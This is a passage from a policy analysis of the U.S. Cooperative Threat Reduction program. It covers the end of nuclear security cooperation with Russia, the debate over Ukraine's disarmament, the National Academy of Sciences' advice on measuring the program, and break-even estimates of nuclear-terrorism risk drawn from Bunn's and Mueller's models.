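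Each side blamed the other. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that Rosatom pointed to the canceled visits and said it was ready to resume work when the Americans were. Nunn and Lugar called Russia's decision "short-sighted". In The World's *Nuclear security cooperation gets put on ice* (2015), Matthew Bunn, who had studied Russian nuclear security since the 1990s, said that accepting American help was "no longer politically sustainable" in Russia. His explanation fits the events best, because the Defense Ministry had pulled out before anyone expected a war in Ukraine.

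A few projects continued after 2014, including work at sites that did not belong to Rosatom. In October 2016, Russia ended an agreement on converting research reactors to fuel that cannot be used in bombs. Only one Russian reactor, the Argus in Moscow, had been converted under the agreement, though Russia said the work was largely complete, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

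### What outsiders can still know

In 2020 GAO reported that American help had improved security at Russian nuclear sites but that little was known about the sites' current condition. Nobody outside Russia could say how well the sites had maintained the American-funded equipment. The Energy Department had not finished all its planned improvements by 2014, although its records suggested that most sites had become better at maintaining their own systems.

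The last informed judgments were fairly favorable. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding US-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, written as the work was winding down, calls security in Russia "dramatically better" than in the 1990s, though some important weaknesses remained. GAO's David Trimble pointed to one of them in an interview, *Russian Nuclear Material Safety* (2020), saying Russia might not be paying enough attention to theft by insiders.

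Outsiders can still read Russian regulations, follow court cases and count seizures of smuggled material abroad. Satellite pictures can show that a fence is standing, but outsiders can't tell from any of these sources whether an alarm works or whether the staff follow the two-person rule. Any estimate of the program's present benefit therefore rests on observations more than ten years old. The lack of newer observations is not evidence that the sites have decayed, since Russia has strong reasons of its own to guard its material and far more money to do it than in 1994.

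### What Russia could undo

The program's results differ greatly in how long they last without further work.

| Result | What would undo it | Who must keep paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed silos, submarines and bombers | Building new ones | Nobody |
| 500 tons of bomb uranium diluted for reactor fuel | Enriching new uranium | Nobody |
| Bomb uranium flown out of Kazakhstan | Producing or importing more | Nobody in Kazakhstan |
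| 25 tons of plutonium stored at Mayak | Theft, or a Russian decision to reuse it | Russia |
| Fences, cameras and inventories | Neglect | Russia |
| Trained guards and accountants | Retirement and turnover | Russia |
| American access to Russian sites | It has already ended | Both governments |

The largest lasting gain came from a uranium deal that was not part of CTR. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute uranium enriched to about 90 percent down to 4 or 5 percent over 20 years, as UNIDIR's *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium* (2023) explains. The deal covered 500 tons, enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Russia still has enrichment plants and could make more, but it cannot recover the uranium that American reactors have burned as fuel.

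Some removals moved the risk of theft to Russia instead of ending it. World Nuclear News' *Russia urges continued cooperation with USA* reports that Russia took back 2,136 kilograms of highly enriched fuel from research reactors in other countries between 2002 and early 2015. Thieves can no longer steal that fuel from a poorly guarded institute abroad, but until Russia dilutes it, its safety depends on the same Russian guards and inventories that Americans can no longer inspect.

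The destruction of weapons was permanent, but it did not prevent Russia from building replacements. Russia has since replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles, and some of the warheads the Scorecard counted as "deactivated" could have gone back into service if Russia had kept them intact. Treaties set the limits on arsenal size. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on February 5, 2026, though inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Russia is now free to load more warheads onto its existing missiles.

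Even so, Russia is far from rebuilding what it scrapped. Its stockpile of about 4,400 warheads is roughly a sixth of the Soviet total in 1991. Restoring the rest would take new factories, new material and many years. CTR's demolition work made a return to Soviet numbers slow and expensive, which is a benefit even if some of the old missiles would never have become threats.

### Was disarming Ukraine a mistake?

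For two decades, supporters listed Ukraine's disarmament among the program's greatest successes. Then Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine if one of them broke the promise.

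Critics can point to a prediction that came true. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional weapons, that no Western country would guarantee its security, and that only a nuclear deterrent would reliably keep the peace. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm when he was president, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it and that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine. On this view, the program removed the only thing that might have prevented the largest European war since 1945, and other governments learned from it never to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for promises.

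The usual reply is that the warheads on Ukraine's soil gave it no deterrent, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would have had to take over the weapons, replace the codes and learn to maintain the warheads, all while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the United States opposed it. Critics answer that a country whose factories had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles could have managed this eventually. Perhaps it could, but Russia would have had strong reason to attack before it finished, and Ukraine would have faced that danger in 1993 without the Western aid and weapons it received after 2022.

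Defenders also point to dangers that are easy to forget because of the war. A nuclear Ukraine would have had to guard its warheads through years when wages went unpaid, a problem that also worried Americans about Russia. Every later crisis with Moscow, over gas, Crimea or the Black Sea Fleet, would have involved two nuclear powers. If deterrence had failed even once, far more people could have died than in the present war.

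A narrower criticism of CTR itself is that, besides missiles, it paid to scrap Ukraine's heavy bombers, including Backfires that could also carry conventional weapons. By then the warheads had been gone for years, so scrapping the planes did little to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, and Ukraine might have found a use for some of them after 2014. But old bombers are costly to keep flying and would have been easy targets for Russian air defenses.

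Disarming Ukraine achieved Congress's 1991 goal of keeping the Soviet breakup from creating another nuclear power, and no warhead is known to have gone missing on the way to Russia. Whether it also left Ukraine worse off depends on whether Ukraine could have turned the weapons into a working deterrent before Russia stopped it. That seems less likely than not, but Russia's invasion has made the success much harder to celebrate. The clearest failure was the security assurances, which Russia broke with little penalty.

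### The program today

CTR no longer operates in Russia. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much of its CTR money outside the former Soviet Union as inside it, and countries in Africa, the Middle East, South Asia and Southeast Asia had become eligible for the program. In 2014 the program helped destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons outside the country, because the civil war made it impossible to destroy them there.

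Congress authorized about $350 million for CTR for fiscal 2025 and about $283 million for fiscal 2026, compared with $508 million in 2012. Biological work has been the largest part of the program for more than a decade. CTR helps laboratories secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks, trains border forces to stop smuggled weapons material, and supports nuclear and chemical security. Recent partners have included Ukraine, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Iraq, the Philippines and Kenya.

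In March 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that the United States was running a biological weapons program in Ukraine, and cited laboratories that CTR had supported. The UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such program.

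## How did official reviewers say the program should be measured?

In October 2009, when CTR was almost 18 years old, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop measures of its "impact and effectiveness". The order was part of the defense act for fiscal 2010 and also appears in the U.S. Code's *Metrics for the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012). The Pentagon had 270 days to describe its measures. The National Academy of Sciences would then review them and suggest others if necessary. After that, the secretary of defense had 90 days to tell Congress what he would do about the recommendations.

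Congress wanted new measures because counting missiles was enough to judge a missile program, but a growing share of the money was going to help other countries detect disease outbreaks and smugglers. Skeptics told the National Academy of Sciences that biological work did not belong in the defense budget unless the foreign scientists or their programs had been involved with weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the ability to make dangerous germs had already spread around the world, so the United States needed to know and influence the people who had it.

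### What the Pentagon proposed

The Department of Defense (2010) sent Congress its metrics report in September, more than a month late. The report covered four parts of CTR. A fifth, the elimination of missiles, submarines and bombers, kept its existing Scorecard measures, which the Academy did not review. The review therefore did not address how many missiles Russia would have scrapped without the program.

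| Part of CTR | Main measures proposed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Tons of nerve agent destroyed | Worker safety and emissions |
| Warhead security | Storage sites upgraded, train shipments | Whether the guards and alarms would stop a thief |
| Border security | Miles of border and number of ports improved | How many smugglers still got through |
| Biological work | 49 indicators, from laboratory rules to reporting times | Which indicators mattered most |

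Pentagon officials acknowledged the limits of these measures. On border security, they wrote that they were "unable to show quantitatively that proliferation has, in fact, been prevented". They also warned that counting new laboratories could encourage managers to keep building them when the staff of existing ones needed training. They said the measures were not meant to determine whether the program's activities were the "right" ones. Every measure could therefore improve even if the program was working on the wrong problem.

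The gaps were largest for warhead security. The Defense and Energy Departments had agreed on eight principles for judging whether a country could maintain its own security systems. The Pentagon had no measures yet for two of them, testing whether security worked and making sure that staff followed procedures, though these two most directly affect whether a thief would succeed. For other principles, it planned to count trained personnel or check that a technical library existed.

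Part of the problem was that CTR staff could not enter the storage sites and trained Russian instructors elsewhere. The National Academy of Sciences also notes that the Pentagon could count the secure railcars it supplied but could not independently count the warhead shipments they made. The Scorecard's figure for train shipments therefore depended on Russian information.

### How the Academy ranked measures

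The Academy appointed a committee of eight, chaired by Jay Davis of the Hertz Foundation, and published its review in 2012. The Pentagon paid for the study, as Congress had required. Some members visited border and health projects in Ukraine. The Pentagon had first applied the new metrics in early 2011, and the committee saw only preliminary results from them.

The National Academy of Sciences began by sorting measures into six categories. The examples here apply its definitions to CTR.

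| Category | What it describes | CTR example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Resources going in | A partner country's budget for maintaining its laboratories |
| Process | How the work is done | Safety procedures in a laboratory |
| Environment | Conditions outside the managers' control | The partner's political stability |
| Output | Direct results of the work | A change in how often border guards catch smugglers |
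| Value | Progress toward the objective | Dangerous germs moved into fewer, safer collections |
| Benefit-cost | Benefits compared with costs | Reduction in danger per dollar |

"Value" is close to what other evaluators call an outcome. The biological program had no benefit-cost measures at all.

The committee then asked whether each measure tracked the objective directly or used a proxy, as doctors do when they use cholesterol to judge the risk of heart disease. It also asked whether the measure's scale was natural or constructed. A natural scale has a commonly understood unit, such as tons or silos, while a constructed scale has levels that somebody has to define, as with a five-star safety rating for cars. Combining the answers gives four types of measure, which the committee ranked.

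| Preference | Type | CTR example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, natural | Missiles dismantled, when the objective is to dismantle missiles |
| 2 | Direct, constructed | A graded score for detecting disease in an exercise, when the objective is the ability to detect it |
| 3 | Proxy, natural | Tons of ordinary contraband seized, as a sign of the ability to stop nuclear smuggling |
| 4 | Proxy, constructed | A rating of a country's laboratory laws, as a sign of safe practice |

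The committee thought it more important for a measure to be direct than to have a natural scale, because a precise count of the wrong thing does not help a manager much. Where no direct, natural measure existed, it advised breaking the objective into smaller tasks or designing a scale, and using proxies only if neither was practical. It objected to rating laws, one such proxy, because a country's laboratories can be careless under good laws or careful under laws that look nothing like American ones.

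The ranking has a weakness because officials can make a measure more direct by narrowing the objective. The Pentagon defined the chemical program's goal as destroying the nerve-agent munitions at one Russian depot, so the tons destroyed there measured the goal directly. If the goal had been to keep terrorists from getting Russian chemical weapons, the same figure would have been a proxy covering about a seventh of the stockpile. The committee noticed that the stated goal was the goal of a single project, and it recommended another measure if the Pentagon hoped its help would also speed up destruction at other depots.

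### Chicken legs and the threat to the United States

The committee mainly criticized the Pentagon for not explaining how its activities reduced threats to the United States. It gave two examples. CTR could help East African countries track respiratory disease, and Ukrainian border guards had intercepted smuggled frozen chicken legs. The committee thought there was a strong case for counting both as successes, but only if the Pentagon explained how they reduced threats to the United States.

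For the chicken legs, the argument would be roughly that better-equipped guards catch more smugglers of every kind, so they would also be more likely to stop someone smuggling uranium, who might use the same routes. Border services must rely on such indirect evidence because they almost never encounter nuclear material. The committee reported that experts were cautiously optimistic that encounters were rare because such smuggling was rare, and not just hard to detect.

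The argument's main weakness is that the two cargoes differ. A truckload of frozen chicken is bulky and needs refrigeration, while a bomb's worth of uranium would fit in a suitcase, so a patrol that is good at finding chicken could easily miss uranium. Chicken seizures are decent evidence that guards are at their posts and searching vehicles, but poor evidence that they would recognize shielded uranium.

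Better disease tracking in East Africa could help doctors recognize a deliberate release of germs sooner and limit the deaths, but it would do less to prevent the attack. It would also save lives in ordinary outbreaks. That is a good reason to pay for it, but it doesn't answer the skeptics' question of whether the Defense Department should.

Even a good count of seizures is hard to interpret, and the same is true of arrests at the border. The number of people the U.S. Border Patrol caught crossing illegally fell 73 percent, from 1.7 million in fiscal 2000 to 463,362 in 2010. Better enforcement may have discouraged people from trying, but the recession may also have given them less reason to come, or they may have learned to avoid capture. The committee thought it reasonable to see the decline as an improvement but was not certain of the cause.

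The Border Patrol had tried a constructed scale instead. Local officials rated each stretch of border on five levels, from "controlled" down to "remote/low activity". On the border with Mexico, 873 of 1,993 miles reached one of the top two levels, which together counted as "operational control". But only 129 of those miles were in the top level, where agents could probably catch people as they crossed. The scale measured resources as well as results, so a sector could improve its rating partly by getting more equipment.

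CTR's "miles of border improved" measure had the same problem, and there was no total to compare it with. The committee wanted the Pentagon to publish the number of miles that needed work alongside the number finished, and to explain how it had chosen them. It acknowledged that the work was better than the measure. In Ukraine, American and Ukrainian officials had ranked stretches of border by risk and started with the most dangerous one, but the measure would have counted a mile of impassable swamp the same as a mile of that stretch.

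### Weighting the measures

In its first trial of the new metrics, the Pentagon gave all 49 biological indicators equal weight. The committee counted 20 of them as proxies for good laboratory procedures and only four as measures of outcomes, one of them a duplicate. Procedures therefore made up 41 percent of a country's score and outcomes 8 percent. Another 23 applied only when a disease outbreak occurred, and the remaining two concerned budgets. The committee thought that about 11 measures would be enough.

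It suggested choosing and weighting the measures with a method called swing weighting, in which a measure's weight depends on its importance and on how much it can vary among the options. Safety matters to most car buyers, for example, but a buyer considering only five-star cars can ignore the safety rating because it is the same for every car.

For CTR, the committee replaced variation among options with the gap between what a country could do and what it needed to do. Its example gives the most important measure 100 points and the others points relative to that. The four measures in the table and their points come from that example. Each measure's weight is its points divided by the total of 185. The two countries' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

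| Measure | Points | Weight | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous germs are secure | 100 | 54.1% | 20 | 80 |
| Partner budgets for upkeep | 50 | 27.0% | 50 | 50 |
| Staff detect and report disease on time | 25 | 13.5% | 40 | 40 |
| Major safety plans exist | 10 | 5.4% | 100 | 10 |
| **Score with equal weights** | | | **52.5** | **45.0** |
| **Score with swing weights** | | | **35.1** | **62.7** |

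Country A comes out ahead with equal weights because it has written all its plans, but swing weights put Country B well ahead because its germs are secure. Managers who use this method must state which results they care about most, so a critic can dispute a particular number.

The weights are still judgments. The 100 points for secure germs do not come from data on theft or disease, so a score of 62.7 does not mean that 62.7 percent of the danger is gone. The committee also cautioned that adding scores can mislead when measures depend on each other. For instance, moving every sample into one laboratory reduces the danger only if that laboratory is secure.

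Managers also run into difficulty when they use the method to track progress. Once a country has secured all its germs, the gap is closed and the measure's weight should fall to zero. The new weight is useful for deciding what to do next, but evaluators judging past work need to keep the original weights, because recalculating them every year would remove the program's biggest achievement from the score.

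### The case against trials

Around the same time, foreign aid specialists were starting to evaluate their projects with experiments, in which some communities received aid and others served as controls. The committee rejected this approach for CTR, arguing that the program had too few projects for meaningful control groups and that its budgets, objectives and political conditions kept changing.

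Both reasons apply to one-off cases such as Ukraine's disarmament. But a single project could include dozens of border posts, laboratories or guard units, which an evaluator could compare with each other.

In its account of democracy aid, the committee described a 2008 study by the Academies, which recommended that the U.S. Agency for International Development find out what would have happened without its programs. The agency was to collect data before and after each project and, where possible, the same data on comparable groups that did not take part. These groups could be outside the project "by assignment or for other reasons", so the method did not always require a randomized trial.

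In an example with invented numbers, a country has 40 border posts and enough money to equip 20 this year and 20 next year. Officials draw lots to decide which posts go first, and testers try to carry a harmless radioactive source through each post.

| | Sources detected before | Sources detected a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 posts with new equipment | 30% | 75% | +45 points |
| 20 posts still waiting | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

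Detection also improved by 15 points at the posts still waiting for equipment, perhaps because the government had raised every guard's pay. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the equipment would appear to add 45 points, but the better estimate is 45 − 15 = 30. Changing conditions are therefore a reason to have a comparison group, provided the changes affect both groups alike.

The committee's point about changing objectives was stronger, since an experiment is hard to interpret if managers alter the aid halfway through. Some sites may also be too dangerous to leave waiting, and Russia was very unlikely to let Americans choose at random which warhead depots to secure first. Smugglers could also switch to posts without equipment, so the country as a whole would gain less than the test results suggest.

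The committee also wrote that metrics "cannot measure something that does not happen", which is too strong if taken literally. A vaccine trial measures illnesses that did not happen by comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, and the democracy study recommended the same kind of comparison. Ball and Gerber's survey of Russian scientists, which the committee cited, made such a comparison.

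The main obstacle to measuring the program by thefts is that nuclear theft is so rare. If each of the 24 warhead sites the Pentagon upgraded had a 0.1 percent chance of a theft each year, and the upgrades halved that chance, the expected number of thefts over ten years would fall from 0.24 to 0.12. The chance of seeing no thefts would be about 79 percent without the upgrades and 89 percent with them. Because zero thefts is the most likely result either way, even a complete record of thefts could not show whether the upgrades had worked.

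Evaluators can learn more from events that happen often, such as failed alarms, missed inspections or test sources that get past the guards. The committee accepted this when it recommended deriving proxies from a model of what leads to an attack. A trial could show that guards had got better at finding test sources, but any estimate of how much this changed the chance of a nuclear attack would still depend on the model.

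### Baselines, exercises and outside evaluators

The committee recommended a sequence of steps for new projects:

1. State the program's objectives and how they relate to a threat.
2. Agree with the partner country on objectives for the joint work.
3. Identify the capabilities needed and set an objective for each.
4. Agree on measures, a baseline, milestones and a definition of success.
5. Build the measurements into the work, with exercises where appropriate.
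6. Evaluate the results, both independently and with the partner.
7. Use the findings in later decisions.

Exercises can show whether people can use their equipment, which makes them much better evidence than a count of finished laboratories. The Pentagon had already tested whole disease-surveillance systems this way in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Staff had to recognize a disease in people or animals, collect samples, get them to the right laboratory, diagnose the disease, report it, and destroy or safely store the germs.

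But preparing for these tests took about a year, and the American agencies and contractors involved worked to help the countries pass, so the results probably reflected the staff's best performance more than their everyday work. The committee suggested having outsiders design the exercises and adding surprise tests of randomly chosen parts of a system. It also found that one country got a different result under the Pentagon's new metrics than in the earlier test, although the measures were essentially the same. The committee did not explain the difference, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on a single assessment.

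Measures also have to change when plans do. The Pentagon had intended to build a new laboratory in Ukraine for work on dangerous germs, then decided an upgraded existing building would be cheaper to run. Measured by construction progress, the project would have looked like a failure, even though Ukraine might get a working laboratory sooner. But changing a measure can also hide failure, as the Scorecard's changing targets did.

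The committee warned against moving money from useful activities to ones that were merely easier to measure. Its own recommendations could have had that effect, because exercises are better at testing border posts and laboratories than at measuring trust between scientists, which the biological program was also trying to build.

### What the auditors had already asked for

Much of this advice was old. The National Academies' annotated list, *GAO Reports*, shows that GAO recommended evaluating CTR projects as early as 1994. In 2004, GAO asked the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to compare its annual results with its goals and explain any shortfalls, and the agency agreed.

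In January 2005, the GAO reviewed how the Defense and Energy departments planned their work. The departments were running 39 projects in fiscal 2004, at a cost of about $1.8 billion. Each had a strategy with its own performance measures, but the government had no overall plan that integrated them, so the GAO recommended creating one. The Energy Department agreed. The Defense Department supported better integration but did not say whether it wanted a single plan.

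That June, the GAO reported on the reforms the Pentagon made after the two failed fuel projects. Before 2003, project plans had lacked baselines for judging performance. Under the reforms, managers set a goal and a minimum acceptable result for each measure. For one missile project, the goal was to eliminate Russia's SS-24s by March 2008, and the latest acceptable date was that August. Of 30 officials the GAO interviewed, 24 said the new system had improved the work. They were assessing their own program, and they mainly cited better reporting and clearer expectations.

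The new system still did not include reviews of finished projects. GAO recommended reviewing each one to find out whether it had met its objectives efficiently and what lessons could be applied to later projects. The Pentagon agreed, as it had in 2001.

### Did the Pentagon follow the advice?

The Pentagon had accepted some of the Academy's ideas before the review began. Its 2010 report proposed exercises before and after border improvements, and it planned to ask bodies such as the World Health Organization to check the results of its biological work. It also promised that the Scorecard would start to include the miles of border and number of ports improved. The version on Senator Lugar's website four months later included neither figure, though they may not have been ready.

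Evidence of what changed after 2012 is weaker. The law required the secretary of defense to tell Congress which of the Academy's recommendations he would carry out, but this requirement does not show that the Pentagon adopted any of them. In June 2014, the Congressional Research Service still listed the program's metrics among the issues that concerned Congress. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon ever used swing weights or began reviewing every finished project.

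Congress kept the requirement for metrics when it rewrote the CTR law in December 2014. The U.S. Code's *Metrics for Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* requires the secretary of defense to measure the program's "impact and effectiveness". The secretary must also send Congress an annual report on CTR. This reporting requirement was due to end in 2021, but a 2024 amendment set a new end date of January 1, 2030. Like the 1991 law, the reporting rules have a catch-all clause, which covers anything else the secretary considers relevant to the program's "operation and success".

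## How much risk did the program have to remove to be worth its cost?

Nobody has measured how much the program lowered the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. But a simple calculation gives the smallest reduction that would have justified its cost, and evaluators can then judge whether the program plausibly achieved that much.

### The break-even rule

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attack would do $1 trillion in damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $20 billion. A program that cuts the chance to 1 percent lowers the expected loss by $10 billion, so it is worth funding if it costs less than that.

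Suppose a program costs C, an attack would do damage L, and the program lowers the probability of an attack by d. The benefit is d × L, so the program pays for itself if

d × L > C, or d > C ÷ L

For the first $400 million that Congress allowed in 1991, and an assumed loss of $1 trillion, the threshold is

$400 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points

If the risk was 5 percent without the aid, it had to be below 4.96 percent with it.

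The break-even rule needs an estimate of the harm avoided, unlike the senators' comparison with the defense budget in 1991. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, uses $4 trillion, which covers the destruction and some of the global economic and political effects. *Three Estimated Value of Nuclear Terrorist Attacks Per Year*, a spreadsheet from a University of Washington course, gives $625 billion for an attack that kills or injures 200,000 people in a large industrial country. Both figures are rough, and the spreadsheet is a weak source, but together they give an idea of the range.

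The table shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, at which each sum breaks even.

| Spending | Loss of $625 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authorization, $400 million | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Material protection program, $6.4 billion | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| All three departments to early 2012, $13 billion | 2.08 | 1.30 | 0.33 |

These thresholds ignore inflation and interest. A dollar spent in 1993 was worth more than a dollar of damage in 2006, so adjusting for both would raise the thresholds somewhat, though probably by less than the sixfold gap between the two damage estimates. However, the last row treats the whole $13 billion as spent on preventing a single terrorist attack. Much of that money paid for destroying missiles and chemical weapons, and any reduction in the risk of war or accidents would lower the threshold.

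The program could not have removed more risk than existed, so whether it met the seemingly easy threshold of 2 percentage points or less depends partly on how likely an attack would have been without it.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Bunn's model divides that question into smaller ones, starting with how many terrorist groups want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Each year, each group may make a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one. It can organize a theft by outsiders, recruit insiders, buy on the black market, or persuade a government to help. A group that succeeds must then turn what it has into a working bomb, deliver it, and set it off.

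Bunn offered these values as "one plausible estimate":

| Step | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Groups capable of an attempt | 2 |
| Chance that a group makes an attempt in a given year | 30% |
| Theft by outsiders | 20% of attempts, 20% succeed |
| Theft by insiders | 30% of attempts, 30% succeed |
| Black market purchase | 30% of attempts, 20% succeed |
| Help from a government | 20% of attempts, 5% succeed |
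| Chance of making a working bomb | 40% |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 70% |

To find the chance that an average attempt gets hold of a weapon or material, multiply each route's share of attempts by its success rate and add the four results:

0.04 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.20

Multiplying by the last two steps gives the chance that an attempt ends in an explosion:

0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6 percent

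If two groups each have a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, they make an average of 0.6 attempts a year between them. The annual risk of an attack is then 1 − 0.944⁰·⁶, or about 3.4 percent, and the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or 29 percent. If an attack would cause $4 trillion in damage, the expected loss for the decade is $1.17 trillion.

Bunn did not claim to know these values, and wrote that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. He had some evidence for the number of attempts, since he counted three to six known ones in the previous 15 years. For two groups, that works out to 10 to 20 percent per group per year. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, the ten-year risk would be between 11 and 21 percent.

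The success rates rest on less evidence. Bunn knew of no confirmed terrorist attack on a nuclear site that was clearly meant to steal weapons or material, and none of the confirmed insider thefts seemed to be the work of terrorists. He acknowledged that a 20 percent success rate might look too high for the black market, where the known thieves had found no real buyers, but he thought more competent thieves might have escaped notice. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object that his black market figures are based on just two groups, al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo (the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway), neither of which managed to buy bomb material.

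### What better security buys in the model

In one example in Bunn's article, security upgrades halve the success rate of both kinds of theft and cut the success rate of black market purchases by 40 percent, since future thieves would have less to sell. Groups also become 20 percent less likely to try. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 14 percent.

The table adds two variations calculated with the same formula. In the first, security halves the chance that a theft succeeds and changes nothing else. In the second, security also halves that chance, but every group that would have attempted a theft goes to the black market instead, where the chance of success is still 20 percent.

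| Assumption | Ten-year risk | Fall in expected loss at $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Bunn's sample values | 29% | – |
| Bunn's full example of better security | 14% | $607 billion |
| Thefts half as likely to succeed | 21% | $344 billion |
| The same, but thieves become buyers | 25% | $154 billion |

Even the smallest of these benefits is more than ten times the $13 billion that the three departments received. But the switch to the black market cancels over half the gain from better guards. Downes and Hobbs cite research on a similar switch, in which metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take more hostages and attempt more assassinations, with a similar loss of life. They argue that models like Bunn's, which engineers first used for nuclear reactor parts, are poorly suited to people who can change their plans.

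Bunn also warned that terrorists might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, but his formula does not include that response.

Bunn's model is more convincing about where to spend the money. Earlier models assumed that the risk rises in proportion to the number of sites or the amount of material. Bunn assumed that a few groups make a few attempts and choose the places where they expect to succeed. This assumption supports the National Research Council's preference for modest improvements at many sites over large investments at a few.

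### Mueller's twenty hurdles

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger is far smaller. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he lists 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome, one after another, to build and use a bomb from stolen material. They would have to corrupt insiders who might betray them or sell them something useless, move the material across borders, and assemble a team of scientists and machinists without attracting attention. The team would then have to work in secret for months or longer. Finally, the group would have to smuggle a bomb weighing a ton or more into the target country and have skilled, loyal accomplices waiting there.

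Mueller first gives the terrorists a 50 percent chance at each hurdle, which he considers very generous, and then one in three:

- (1/2)²⁰ = about 1 in 1 million
- (1/3)²⁰ = about 1 in 3.5 billion

Mueller's estimates are for a single attempt. Downes and Hobbs compare the lower one with that of Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who considered an attack within a decade more likely than not, and conclude that experts differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. But they treat both estimates as annual. Bunn's estimate is fairer to compare with Mueller's because it is also for one attempt. Bunn's figure is 5.6 percent, which is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's higher estimate and about 200 million times his lower one.

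The gap looks smaller when expressed as the chance of clearing a single hurdle. To get Bunn's 5.6 percent from 20 hurdles, a group would need an 87 percent chance of clearing each. Few people could say from experience whether the chance of recruiting a reliable machinist is 87 percent or 50 percent, but over 20 hurdles that difference changes the overall chance by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Are the hurdles independent?

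Mueller multiplies the same probability 20 times, which is correct only if groups that clear one hurdle are no more or less likely than others to clear the next. But a group that has already bribed the right insiders, kept its secret and crossed two borders is probably unusually capable, so its chances at the remaining hurdles should be better than average.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a one-in-three chance at every hurdle, and the hundredth has a 90 percent chance. At the first hurdle, the average chance is 33.9 percent, hardly different from Mueller's one in three. But the capable group has a 12 percent chance of clearing all 20, so the chance for a group picked at random is

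0.01 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.0012, or about 1 in 820

Nearly all the danger comes from that one group. An estimate based on the typical terrorist, even an accurate one, would miss it.

Second chances matter just as much. Repeating the whole plot does not help terrorists much if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, since even 100 attempts would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Repeating a single failed step helps them far more. A group that buys fake uranium, for instance, may be able to look for another seller. If the chance at each try is 50 percent, the results are:

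| Tries allowed at each hurdle | Chance of clearing one hurdle | Chance of clearing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 75% | 1 in 315 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 in 14 |

With three tries at every hurdle, Mueller's generous odds lead to a slightly higher risk than Bunn's sample values.

However, terrorists would not get three tries at every hurdle. Mueller describes many failures that would end the plot at once, such as an accomplice informing on the others or a border guard deciding to collect a reward. Armed thieves would have the police after them immediately. The real chance per attempt therefore probably lies between the two men's figures, but that is still a very wide range.

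They also disagree about how hard it would be for a small group to build a nuclear bomb. Mueller quotes two Swiss nuclear physicists, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group", even with good blueprints. Bunn relies on a 1977 study for Congress, which found that a small group with a modest machine shop and no access to secret documents could possibly build a crude bomb. If the chance of making a working bomb were 1 percent instead of 40 percent, and the rest of Bunn's model stayed the same, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 percent to 0.8 percent. Better evidence on this question would do more to settle the dispute than most refinements of the formula.

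The next table shows what share of the risk the program had to remove to justify its $13 billion cost, depending on how large the risk was. It counts only one decade of protection, so the shares would be roughly half as large if the protection lasted two decades. The 8 percent figure is Bunn's result when he halves the chance of making a bomb and the success rate of every route to the material. The last row combines Mueller's generous odds with Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade.

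| Ten-year risk without the program | Share to remove if the loss is $4 trillion | Share to remove if the loss is $625 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1% | 7% |
| 8% | 4% | 26% |
| 1% | 33% | More than all of it |
| 6 in 1 million | More than all of it | More than all of it |

If the risk was near Bunn's figures, the program had to remove very little of it to be worth its cost. If it was near Mueller's, the expected loss for the whole decade was only about $23 million, so even a program that eliminated the risk of nuclear terrorism would not have justified billions.

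Both men were estimating the risk with the program in place, though. Bunn published his model 15 years after the Nunn-Lugar law, and Mueller wrote during the Obama administration. By then many Russian sites had new alarms, vaults and inventories, so stealing the material was probably harder than in 1992. A low estimate for 2010 partly reflects those measures, so using it to argue that they were unnecessary would be circular. But most of Mueller's obstacles, such as recruiting the team and building the bomb, don't depend on security at Russian sites and would have existed in 1992 too.

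### What experts expected in 2005

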